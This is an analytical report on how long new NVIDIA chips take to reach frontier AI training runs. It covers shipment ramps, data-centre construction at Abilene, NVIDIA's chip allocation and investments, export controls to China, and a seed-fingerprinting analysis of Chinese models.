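The best public evidence of training on Rubin comes from MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how quickly a system trains a given model to a set quality. On 16 November, NVIDIA (2026) published Rubin's first results, from version 6.1 of the benchmark. Rubin had the fastest time on six of the seven tests. Per GPU, it was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300.

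The seventh test trains DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. With 1,024 GPUs each, Rubin finished in 4.14 minutes and the GB300 in 8.03. But NVIDIA achieved the fastest time with 10,240 GB300s, ten times as many GPUs as in its largest Rubin entry. NVIDIA presented the GB300 entry as an example of the large clusters it was deploying at the time.

The results show that Rubin can train large models, and that expanding a cluster from 256 to 1,024 GPUs gives more than 97% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would. They don't show whether a cluster of 100,000 GPUs can keep working for the weeks a frontier run takes. Rubin's DeepSeek-V3 result used about 71 GPU-hours in total, which a cluster of that size provides in 2.5 seconds.

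If Rubin takes as long as the H100 and Blackwell did, 14 to 21 months from first shipments, the first frontier model trained on it will appear between late 2027 and the summer of 2028. This is a simple extrapolation from two generations, and a faster production ramp could bring the date forward.

### Has the lag changed?

How long a chip takes to reach a frontier training run depends on which run and which starting date you choose. The next table compares five measures. The first two use the dates of the first and tenth notable models trained on each chip in Epoch AI's dataset. The tenth is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a single unusual model, but it reflects general popularity more than frontier use. All figures are the author's calculations, in months to publication.

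| Measure | V100 | A100 | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipment to first notable model | 4–7 | 11 | 14 | — |
| First shipment to tenth notable model | 21–24 | 18 | 24 | — |
| First shipment to earliest known frontier model | 28–31 | 17 | 14 | 14–21 |
| First shipment to first record | 32–35 | 17 | 29 | 21, if Astra set one |
| Announcement to earliest known frontier model | 33 | 17 | 20 | 23–30 |

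Between the V100 and the H100, the lag to the first notable model at least doubled, while the lag to the earliest known frontier model halved. Both lags are 14 months for the H100 because Inflection-2 was its first notable model and also its earliest known frontier model. On the V100, notable models appeared long before the large language models did. The lag to the tenth notable model shows no clear trend.

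Since the A100, the lag between a chip's announcement and its first frontier training run has grown from 17 months to at least 23, mostly because NVIDIA now announces chips further ahead of their release. The A100 was released when it was announced, the H100 six months after its announcement, and Blackwell more than eight months after. Forecasts of AI progress based on chip announcements should therefore allow for a longer wait than in 2020, even if developers adopt chips just as quickly once they ship.

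Since the A100, the earliest known frontier model trained on each generation has followed the chip's first shipment by 14 to 21 months, with no clear trend. The A100 and H100 lags differ by three months, which is less than the uncertainty in the A100 figure. Publication delays are also large enough to hide a real change, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for more than six months after training ended. The lag appears to have shortened since the V100, but the V100 figure is the least reliable in the record.

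Even exact dates for four generations would be only weak evidence of a trend, because four lags in random order would rise or fall steadily one time in twelve. Better disclosure for TPUs and Trainium would add cases, but Google and Amazon deploy their own chips under different conditions, so their lags may not be comparable with Nvidia's.

A steady lag can also hide faster deployment, because frontier runs have grown. Inflection-2's 5,000 H100s had a combined dense 16-bit peak of about 5 exaFLOP/s, and Astra's cluster had about 50 times as much. Astra's cluster produced a published model 21 months after Blackwell's first production shipments, while Inflection-2 took 14 months from the H100's release. Grok 3 is a fairer comparison with Astra, because xAI also used at least 100,000 GPUs. It took 29 months from the H100's release, eight months longer than Astra took on Blackwell, but this comparison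 rests on one model per generation.

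## From first shipments to a full training cluster

Before a frontier run can start, factories must make the chips, suppliers must build them into racks, and a construction company must put up a building that can power and cool them. Construction can happen while the chips are being made, so the wait is whichever takes longer, plus the time to install the chips.

### Making the chips

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's chips, prints their circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. A Blackwell GPU contains two dies. TSMC mounts them on a shared base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. This packaging step, called CoWoS, has its own production lines and limits.

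Epoch AI assumes that a finished GPU ships about 10 weeks after TSMC completes its wafer, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. This estimate includes about 8 weeks from the start of packaging to shipment but excludes the time needed to make the wafer.

Packaging also limits how many chips NVIDIA can ship. Analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts expect 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, but is forecast to grow only 1.4-fold in 2026. NVIDIA has to share this capacity with AMD, Google and Amazon.

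Manufacturing problems delayed Blackwell. In August 2024, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report that a design flaw would hold up the chips. According to Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang*, TSMC found the flaw late in production. The chips worked, but the yield, the share of usable chips, was low. NVIDIA changed the mask, the pattern TSMC uses to print the circuits, and told investors in late August that yields had improved.

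Production chips came out in early December, a little over three months later. Much of that wait was unavoidable, because wafers printed with a new mask have to go through the factory from the beginning, and finished wafers then take about 10 weeks to become GPUs. The three-month figure for the total delay is less certain, because it came from two unnamed people in the supply chain before NVIDIA had announced the fix.

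NVIDIA began supplying Blackwell GPUs before yields improved. TechPowerUp reports that the company sent customers samples in the second quarter of 2024 and made some low-yielding chips to meet demand, which reduced its profit margins. In HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*, Huang explains that the GPU was one of seven new types of chip that a Blackwell computer required, and that all seven had to enter production at the same time. A shortage of any one of them would have delayed the rest.

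Rubin may have slipped as well. A 2026 forecast in I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* cut Rubin's share of NVIDIA's high-end GPU shipments that year from 29% to 22%. NVIDIA describes Rubin as its fastest ramp ever, which is consistent with a delay because shipments can start late and still grow quickly.

### Racks, power and buildings

GPUs can ship months before they are running in a working rack. In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that the NVL72 racks were overheating and that NVIDIA had asked its suppliers to change the design several times. Oracle received its first GB200 racks at Abilene in June 2025, six months after the first production chips came out.

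The racks also need an unusual amount of power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the computing equipment in a 50,000-GPU building there draws 103 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, or almost 150 kilowatts for each group of 72. The building has to remove the same amount of heat, largely through liquid cooling, so a hall designed for air-cooled servers may be unsuitable.

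Construction time varies more than the length of any other stage. xAI completed Colossus, its cluster of 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but it used an existing factory. Epoch AI considers one to two years more typical for a data centre of that size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the largest sites it tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power.

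A cluster's power supply can arrive after its chips. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online.

The table gives the length of each stage. The author calculated every interval that has two dates.

| Stage | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to first production shipments | 6 months (March to 21 September 2022) | 8–9 months (18 March to early December 2024) |
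| Finished wafer to shipped GPU (assumed) | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| First shipments to outselling the previous generation | 4 months (21 September 2022 to January 2023) | 5 months (early December 2024 to April 2025) |
| First shipments to general availability in a large cloud | 10 months (21 September 2022 to 26 July 2023, AWS) | 3–4 months (early December 2024 to 18 March 2025, Azure) |
| Start of construction to working chips | 4 months (122 days, Colossus) | 16 months (31 May 2024 to 26 September 2025, first Abilene building) |
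| First racks to a full building | — | 3–4 months (June to 26 September 2025, first Abilene building) |

Epoch AI based the sales figures in the third row on NVIDIA's comments to investors. The figures show that NVIDIA can switch most of its sales to a new generation within half a year. A single developer can still wait much longer for enough chips.

### A simple model of the wait

Suppose that NVIDIA ships r more chips each month than the month before. After t months it is shipping r × t chips a month, and it has shipped r × t² / 2 in total. A buyer that always receives a share s of them holds s × r × t² / 2. The time it takes that buyer to collect N chips is therefore

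t = √(2N / (s × r)),

plus installation time. As an illustration, let r be 100,000. A buyer with a 10% share then collects 100,000 chips in about 4.5 months and 400,000 in about 9. With a 1% share, 100,000 chips take about 14 months.

Blackwell's actual ramp was slower than that. NVIDIA said it had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, while Epoch AI's model, based on revenue and prices, gives 2.54 million. Over the 12 months from the end of October 2024, when the first production quarter began, these totals imply an r of about 35,000 to 42,000.

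| Buyer's share and cluster size | Months if r = 100,000 (illustrative) | Months if r = 35,000–42,000 (fitted to Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 100,000 chips | 4.5 | 7–8 |
| 10%, 400,000 chips | 9 | 14–15 |
| 1%, 100,000 chips | 14 | 22–24 |

Epoch AI describes most of its shipment estimates as uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Because of the square root, an error of that size changes the wait by only about a fifth.

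The assumption of a steady rise is a bigger problem. Blackwell brought in $11.0 billion of revenue in its first quarter of production, which would be 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs at Epoch AI's prices of $33,000 to $42,000 each. The fitted line gives 160,000 to 190,000. Some of the revenue may have come from other equipment, but shipments probably rose faster at first than in the model. Once the factories are full, shipments level off and the model overestimates them.

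The buyer's share also varies, because NVIDIA and its customers negotiate who gets the early chips. A buyer's chips don't all go to one place. Oracle, for example, delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI customers in about three months in 2026, and fewer than half went to Abilene. The model also leaves out the data center itself, and it counts chips when they ship rather than when they start working.

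Even so, the model shows why larger clusters take longer. If a frontier cluster is ten times as large while the ramp and the buyer's share stay the same, the wait is about 3.2 times as long. To keep the wait the same, NVIDIA would have to make its ramp ten times as steep or give the buyer a larger share.

Between Hopper and Blackwell, cluster size grew by a larger factor than the steepness of the shipment ramp. Epoch AI's revenue and price figures imply that NVIDIA shipped about a million H100s by January 2024, some 16 months after their release, which gives an r of about 8,000. Blackwell's ramp was therefore four to five times as steep, but GPT-6 Astra used about 20 times as many chips as the first known frontier run on the H100. Under the shipment model, the wait would double if both companies received the same share of chips. The actual lag from first shipments to publication rose by half,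 from 14 to 21 months. A smaller increase is plausible because part of that lag is spent training and testing the AI model, which doesn't depend on the ramp. However, the comparison rests on two runs by companies with different access to chips.

Google's TPUs have much shorter production ramps, according to Epoch AI, because production tends to switch from one chip to the next with little overlap. Google also used to keep nearly all its TPUs for itself. It published PaLM, which was trained on TPU v4 chips, in April 2022, a month before cloud customers could preview the TPU v4.

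### Abilene

OpenAI's site in Abilene shows how either chips or buildings can delay a cluster. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, constructs the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Construction began in June 2024, about six months before production shipments of Blackwell began. Crusoe planned to power the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and complete the other six by mid-2026 (Crusoe, 2025). In May 2025, it said each building could hold up to 50,000 Blackwell GPUs.

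The number of planned chips grew quickly. In early 2025, Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs* reported that Oracle would install 16,000 GB200s by the end of the summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. If these figures refer to GB200 modules rather than single GPUs, there would be twice as many GPUs. By May, the plan was for 400,000 chips costing $40 billion, all in operation by mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *Oracle to Buy $40 Billion Worth of Nvidia Chips*. That matches eight buildings of 50,000 GPUs each.

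| Date | Planned | Actual or estimated GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 16,000 GB200s by the end of the summer | About 50,000 |
| December 2025 | — | More than 96,000 |
| End of May 2026 | 400,000 by mid-2026 | About 170,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | — | About 300,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026 (early plan) | About 400,000, unconfirmed |

The December figure comes from Oracle, as reported in Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*. The author calculated the May figure from Oracle's quarterly deliveries. The others are Epoch AI's estimates or follow from its count of working buildings.

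Crusoe kept to its schedule for the first two buildings. It had power in both within a year of starting work, and Oracle's first racks arrived that same month. Crusoe announced that OpenAI was running early training and inference there by the end of September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first building was full by 26 September and the second by 24 December. So 100,000 GPUs, about as many as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, were in place 12 to 13 months after Blackwell's first production shipments in early December 2024.

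The other six buildings were late. In 2026, Crusoe expected to complete the site by the end of the year, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads*. By September, Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI dates the last two to 1 November by assuming that they took as long to finish as an earlier one.

Oracle's deliveries suggest that unfinished buildings, rather than a shortage of chips, caused this delay. In Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle reports delivering 131,000 GPUs at Abilene from June to August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 69,000 in the earlier quarter and about 200,000 across both, which is the number four buildings hold. If the GPUs delivered by December had filled the first two buildings, Oracle delivered almost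 none from then until the end of February. NVIDIA was shipping Blackwell in large volumes at the time, but the third and fourth buildings weren't ready.

Outside estimates of when such sites start running can be off by a month or more. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational. Oracle then posted that 200 megawatts were running, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch AI changed its date for the other two to 23 May. Even that date may be slightly early, because 69,000 GPUs would fill the third building and less than half of the fourth.

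The site's growth closely matches the square-root formula, but this is probably a coincidence, since the formula describes chip shipments and the wait for the later GPUs depended on construction. If 100,000 GPUs take 12 months, the formula gives about 21 months for 300,000. Oracle reached that number 21 months after the first production shipments (early December 2024 to 10 September 2026).

### Serving a larger model

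A developer may have enough new chips to train a model long before it has enough to offer that model to all its users. In late 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, estimated that public cloud access would come 6 to 9 months after the first deliveries of a new system. Installing enough systems to serve a large user base would then take another 12 to 18 months, for a total of 18 to 27 months.

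The reason is that a group of closely linked GPUs needs enough memory to hold all of a model's parameters, plus working data for each conversation, to generate text quickly. Eight H100s have about 0.6 terabytes of memory in total and eight B200s about 1.4, while a GB200 rack has about 14. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in the rack. On the older servers, a developer would have to split it across several machines joined by slower connections, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

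A company that serves most of its users on H100s therefore has a reason to keep its next main model small, even if it already has a Blackwell cluster that could train a larger one. Nesov thought this was why GPT-5 had to be a smaller model. A developer can still train the large model and sell it at a high price, or use it to help train a smaller one.

The ramp formula helps explain why serving takes so much longer. Under its assumptions, a buyer receives the first quarter of its chips in half the total time. If a developer needs 100,000 GPUs for training and 400,000 for training and serving together, it could complete the training cluster halfway through the wait for all 400,000.

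Nesov's first estimate is reasonable as an average, but the delays range from under two months for the A100 on Google Cloud (14 May to early July 2020) to 10 months for the H100 on AWS. The delay for Blackwell on Azure was three to four months, or at least eight if counted from the first customer samples.

The second estimate can start from Azure's opening on 18 March 2025. Adding 12 to 18 months gives a date between March and September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in that period, which is consistent with the estimate. But OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so it's impossible to tell whether it had been waiting for enough chips to serve them.

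The evidence on capacity favours the later end of the range. Nesov expected Abilene to reach about one gigawatt around the summer, and in September it had three quarters of its planned 1.2 gigawatts. That month, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies were looking for 20 to 30 megawatt sites because the gigawatt projects were behind. At Abilene's power consumption per GPU, such a site holds roughly 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. That is too few for a frontier training run but useful for serving models, because separate copies at different sites can answer different users.

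### Are lead times getting longer?

Epoch AI argues that the time from planning a model to deploying it grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in a company's computing stock. A company can rent up to about $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately. For up to $1 billion worth, it has to buy them, which takes about half a year. Beyond that, it needs a new data centre (one to two years), then a very large one with its own power plant (two to three years), and at around $300 billion, a new chip factory (four to five years).

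Longer lead times also slow growth, Epoch AI argued, because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. At the time, OpenAI's stock of compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch AI expected it to take until around 2035.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it at about a year in one passage and eight months in another, and says it could be four months. Colossus shows that a determined company can build much faster than usual. The argument also concerns a company's whole stock of chips, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by taking chips from other work.

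The total supply of computing power shows no obvious slowdown so far. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because an average over several years can hide a recent change, and the total can keep growing quickly while each company's projects take longer.

The Stargate sites partly support the argument. Abilene will have taken about 29 months to complete, from 31 May 2024 to 1 November 2026, if Epoch AI's date for the last buildings is right. Five later sites of 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts started between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects all five to finish roughly three years later, in the last quarter of 2028.

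A frontier run doesn't need a finished site, though. Abilene had room for 100,000 GPUs when it was a quarter complete. The developer of the two-gigawatt site in neighbouring Shackelford County planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, two years before the site's expected completion. OpenAI could therefore have space for a large Rubin cluster well before 2028, if fitting-out and power supply keep pace.

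## Who receives the first chips

How long a buyer waits for a full cluster depends heavily on its share of NVIDIA's shipments. NVIDIA decides that share, mostly in private negotiations.

### How NVIDIA rations chips

*Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), an account of that year's shortage, describes NVIDIA as raising prices, but not enough to bring demand down to supply. An eight-GPU H100 server cost $300,000 to $380,000, yet most cloud companies and large AI developers still wanted more than they could get. The account concludes that allocation depended on which customers NVIDIA preferred. Its sources are largely anonymous engineers and executives, so it gives the buyers' view.

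A likely reason NVIDIA doesn't sell only to the highest bidders is that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could outbid almost everyone else, and all four design their own chips. Selling to smaller companies as well lets NVIDIA keep customers that have no alternative chip. This motive is inferred, as NVIDIA has not stated it.

Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to "allocate fairly" and that it made no sense to send chips to a customer whose data centre wasn't ready. Waiting until customers are ready prevents stockpiling, but it also favours companies that started building early. Work at Abilene, for example, began before anyone outside NVIDIA and its partners had a production Blackwell chip. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, NVIDIA lists the availability of data centres, energy and capital among the challenges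 for its customers' expansion.

Early orders matter too, because production can't increase quickly to meet demand. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* estimates that an H100 takes about six months from the start of production until it is ready for sale, and guesses that large customers reserve factory capacity a year or more ahead. A developer that waits to see how a new chip performs is therefore behind those that ordered without waiting. NVIDIA may also ask for payment in advance. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that customers had to pay a year ahead. As a competitor, Ross had an obvious interest in the matter, and prepayment terms probably differ between customers.

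The largest developers start talking to NVIDIA long before they can place an order. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, one of its engineers said that the company had asked NVIDIA about Blackwell three years earlier. That would be early February 2023, about 13 months before NVIDIA announced the chip on 18 March 2024. Such early notice would have helped OpenAI plan its models and data centres around the chip before other buyers had heard of it, though the statement doesn't show that the conversations earned OpenAI a larger allocation.

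### Investments and guarantees

NVIDIA also invests in its customers. The clearest early case is CoreWeave, a cloud company that began as a cryptocurrency miner and received $100 million from NVIDIA in April 2023. By August, CoreWeave had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, which estimated that Google's far larger cloud business had about 25,000. The CoreWeave figure includes chips that weren't yet running, so the comparison overstates CoreWeave's lead, but the start-up was plainly receiving as many chips as some of the world's largest companies.

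Inflection AI published the first known frontier model trained on H100s, using chips rented from CoreWeave and Microsoft. NVIDIA owned part of CoreWeave and took part in Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round in June 2023. By that August, Inflection had trained an earlier model on 3,500 H100s, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, expected 22,000 to be operational by December. These investments suggest that NVIDIA may have favored companies it part-owned when allocating early chips, but it may simply have invested in companies that were about to spend a lot of money on them.

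This support has since grown and taken a new form. In September 2025 NVIDIA agreed, under a $6.3 billion order, to buy capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. NVIDIA's filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 describes similar deals with several newer cloud companies, in which NVIDIA commits to renting computing capacity from a company that buys its systems (NVIDIA, 2026). The cloud company can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers better terms. Because NVIDIA carries much of the risk that the chips will sit idle, a young company can more easily borrow the money to buy them.

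NVIDIA also guarantees data-centre leases. Its guarantees for cloud partners total at most $3.5 billion. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantees capped at $105 billion for a site in Ohio where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. In exchange, the site will host only NVIDIA systems, with limited exceptions. The first of the site's nine phases should be ready in the year ending January 2029.

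A rule that chips go to companies with finished data centres looks neutral when customers finance their own buildings, but less so when NVIDIA helps some of them meet it.

### The shortages in numbers

In August 2023, Microsoft's and Google's clouds were effectively full for companies looking for hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon's was nearly full. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* estimated that the main buyers wanted about 432,000 chips, worth $15 billion. The estimate included 50,000 for OpenAI, 30,000 for each of four big clouds, 100,000 for smaller clouds and 10,000 each for Anthropic and three other developers. These figures are guesses, and they count some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for the developer renting from it. The total also includes the highest figure for Meta, 100,000. With the lower figure of 25,000, it would be 357,000.

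Supply then grew quickly. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the quarter to January 2024, according to Epoch AI. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). So the worst of the Hopper shortage lasted roughly a year, which was long enough to determine who trained on the chip first.

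A few companies received a disproportionate share of the chips. The market research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, more than twice the 224,000 bought by Meta, the next-largest American buyer. NVIDIA said that large cloud providers accounted for 45% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2024. Microsoft used its chips for its cloud customers and its own products as well as for OpenAI, so its total doesn't show how many OpenAI had.

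Blackwell was scarce before it shipped in volume. In October 2024, *NVIDIA "Blackwell" GPUs are Sold Out for 12 Months* (AleksandarK) relayed a report from Morgan Stanley analyst Joe Moore, who had met NVIDIA's executives, that new customers would have to wait a year. Customers were ordering Blackwell in the hundreds of thousands, compared with tens of thousands for Hopper. This account is second-hand, but it fits NVIDIA's own announcement thirteen months later that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (NVIDIA, 2025).

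Rubin's first shipments brought in $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), compared with $11.0 billion for Blackwell's first production quarter. NVIDIA says Rubin racks are running at five cloud companies. Two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer firms, so they no longer have to wait until the largest companies have their chips.

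### What customer concentration shows

NVIDIA has to disclose how much of its revenue comes from its largest direct customers. The table gives the figures from its July 2026 filing. The author added up the last column.

| Period | Largest direct customers' shares of revenue | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | 23%, 16% | 39% |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | 16% | 16% |
| Half-year to 27 July 2025 | 20%, 15% | 35% |
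| Half-year to 26 July 2026 | 16%, 15%, 13% | 44% |

Customer concentration fell sharply in the quarterly figures but rose in the half-yearly ones. Both can be true because companies usually name only customers that account for more than about 10% of revenue, so a customer whose share slips from 11% to 9% disappears from the list.

These customers also may not use the chips themselves. NVIDIA's direct customers include distributors and the manufacturers that assemble servers, many of them Taiwanese. NVIDIA estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers in the year to January 2026 was for end users in the United States and Europe. The 16% customer could therefore be a cloud company or a manufacturer that builds racks for several cloud companies.

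In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud and internet companies spent $60.1 billion on NVIDIA's data-centre products, and all other buyers, including newer clouds, spent $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Spending by the other buyers had nearly tripled in a year, while spending by the largest companies had grown by about 70% (calculated from the same figures). This is consistent with NVIDIA spreading its chips more widely, though the other buyers also include ordinary industrial companies.

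None of these figures shows a developer's share directly, because most developers rent their chips. The closest is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, which converts the company's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. By then, NVIDIA had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s. OpenAI therefore had use of perhaps an eighth of all the computing power NVIDIA had sold, though it was not one of NVIDIA's main direct customers.

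### The antitrust complaint

Rivals and some buyers allege that NVIDIA uses scarcity to punish disloyalty. In the same Wall Street Journal article, Ross said that potential customers were afraid to be seen meeting Groq, in case NVIDIA delayed their orders. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether NVIDIA gave better supply and prices to customers that used only its technology or bought its complete systems.

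NVIDIA replied that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. It also denied a Bloomberg report that it had received a subpoena. But it acknowledges in its annual reports that regulators in the European Union, Britain and China have asked about its GPU sales and how it allocates supply.

The complaint is hard to test from outside because favouritism and efficient allocation can look the same. A customer that buys complete NVL72 racks with NVIDIA's own networking may get them running sooner than one that mixes suppliers, which would move it up the queue under the readiness rule. Proving favouritism would require finding a customer that was ready and had ordered in time, but lost its place after buying from a rival. No such case is public. The Ohio guarantee shows that NVIDIA has traded financial help for exclusivity on at least one site, but it contains nothing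 about priority for chips.

No government appears to have brought a case over chip allocation by late summer 2026. The main lawsuits described in the notes to NVIDIA's July 2026 accounts are all shareholder suits, most or all over past sales to cryptocurrency miners. An antitrust suit by the Justice Department would almost certainly have been included. The notes also refer to other, unnamed "regulatory and government inquiries and investigations", from which NVIDIA expects no material harm, so an investigation could still be open. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken competition law, but it concerned the terms of NVIDIA's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

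### Avoiding the queue with other chips

Google designs its own TPUs, pays for their manufacture and installs them in its own data centers, so it doesn't depend on NVIDIA for access to a new generation. Epoch AI estimated that the TPUs Google had deployed by September 2024 had as much computing power as about 650,000 H100s, more than a fifth of the total computing power NVIDIA had sold since the start of 2022.

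Anthropic gets the same kind of supply by renting chips from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's main site, the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at Trainium2's 8-bit speed. OpenAI's site in Abilene had more than 96,000 Blackwell GPUs that December, or about 240,000 H100s at Epoch AI's conversion rate of 2.53 H100s per GPU. On paper, Anthropic's site had nearly twice the computing power of OpenAI's, and Anthropic didn't have to compete for Blackwell chips to get it.

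But Trainium2 is not a substitute for early access to Blackwell. Each chip has about two-thirds of the H100's 8-bit speed and does about as much arithmetic per watt as Hopper. In 2025 Anthropic gained a very large number of chips, but they were of a standard NVIDIA had reached three years earlier. When power is the limit, as it was at many sites by 2026, a developer gets less computation per megawatt from Trainium2 than from Blackwell. Outsiders also cannot check whether Trainium2 reached a frontier run sooner after its launch than NVIDIA's chips did.

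The evidence for a shorter lag is stronger for Google. Measured from the chip's announcement, the lag for Google's PaLM was shorter than for the first known frontier model trained on the A100, though this measure favours Google. Google does not have to negotiate a chip allocation with an outside seller, and its engineers know years ahead what the next chip will look like.

Both routes still depend on the same suppliers. TSMC packages the TPU and Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's, and all of them need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Packaging was already the main limit on H100 production in 2023, according to a retired industry professional quoted in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, who also said that AMD's competing chip was hard to obtain partly because NVIDIA had taken TSMC's packaging capacity. NVIDIA has since reserved far more. Its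 supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. The new total is more than three times its revenue for the quarter.

A company that designs its own chip probably gets the first few thousand sooner, but designing its own helps less with getting a hundred thousand. The company competes with NVIDIA for packaging lines and memory instead of with other NVIDIA customers for GPUs. Whether this is better depends on who reserved capacity first, and NVIDIA places the larger orders.

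A developer that rents another company's chips also has to wait for that company to allocate them. Google's own researchers can't use the TPUs it rents to Anthropic, and Google decides how to divide them. Anthropic has the best access to alternative chips of any developer, but it evidently wanted more capacity than Google and Amazon were supplying. In 2026 it added capacity from CoreWeave and from SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

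### Export controls as a lag set by law

Ordering early does not exempt Chinese developers from US export rules, which since 2022 have required licences to sell them the fastest chips. NVIDIA has responded by designing slower versions that complied until the rules changed. The table shows the best NVIDIA chip legally on sale in China in each period.

| Period | Best chip on legal sale in China | Compared with the unrestricted chip |
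|---|---|---|
| Until August 2022 | A100 | The same |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | A800, then H800 | Same 16-bit speed, slower links between chips |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | About 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed |
| April to July 2025 | No H20 without a licence | — |
| August to November 2025 | H20 under licence | As above |
| From December 2025 | H200 under licence | The same, but a generation behind Blackwell |

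Permission to sell chips could still lead to few sales. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising NVIDIA's filing for the quarter to October 2025, reports that the H20 rules led NVIDIA to take a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth of the chips under the licences that followed. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Yet in November 2026 NVIDIA's forecast for the following quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

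With the H800, Chinese developers could train at full speed on each chip, though they had to work around its slower links. The law delayed the full Hopper design much longer. More than three years passed between the H100's release and the announcement about the H200 (21 September 2022 to 8 December 2025, calculated by the author). More than two years after Blackwell's first production shipments, the law still requires a licence for it.

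Some Chinese developers seem to have got access to Blackwell chips much sooner than that. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which analyzed models whose parameters anyone can download. Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers computed from a starting number called a seed. The order in which a GPU writes these numbers depends on how many processor cores share the work, and faint traces of them survive training. The analysis searched for the seed and core count that best reproduced those traces. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores in use and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so the core count distinguishes the two pairs from each other and from Hopper chips.

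Six models from four companies matched Blackwell. The lags below run from early December 2024, when production chips came out. For the chip estimates, DePue assumed runs of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Developer | Last model matching Hopper | First model matching Blackwell | Lag (months) | Estimated GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 16–17 | 2,000–2,500 |
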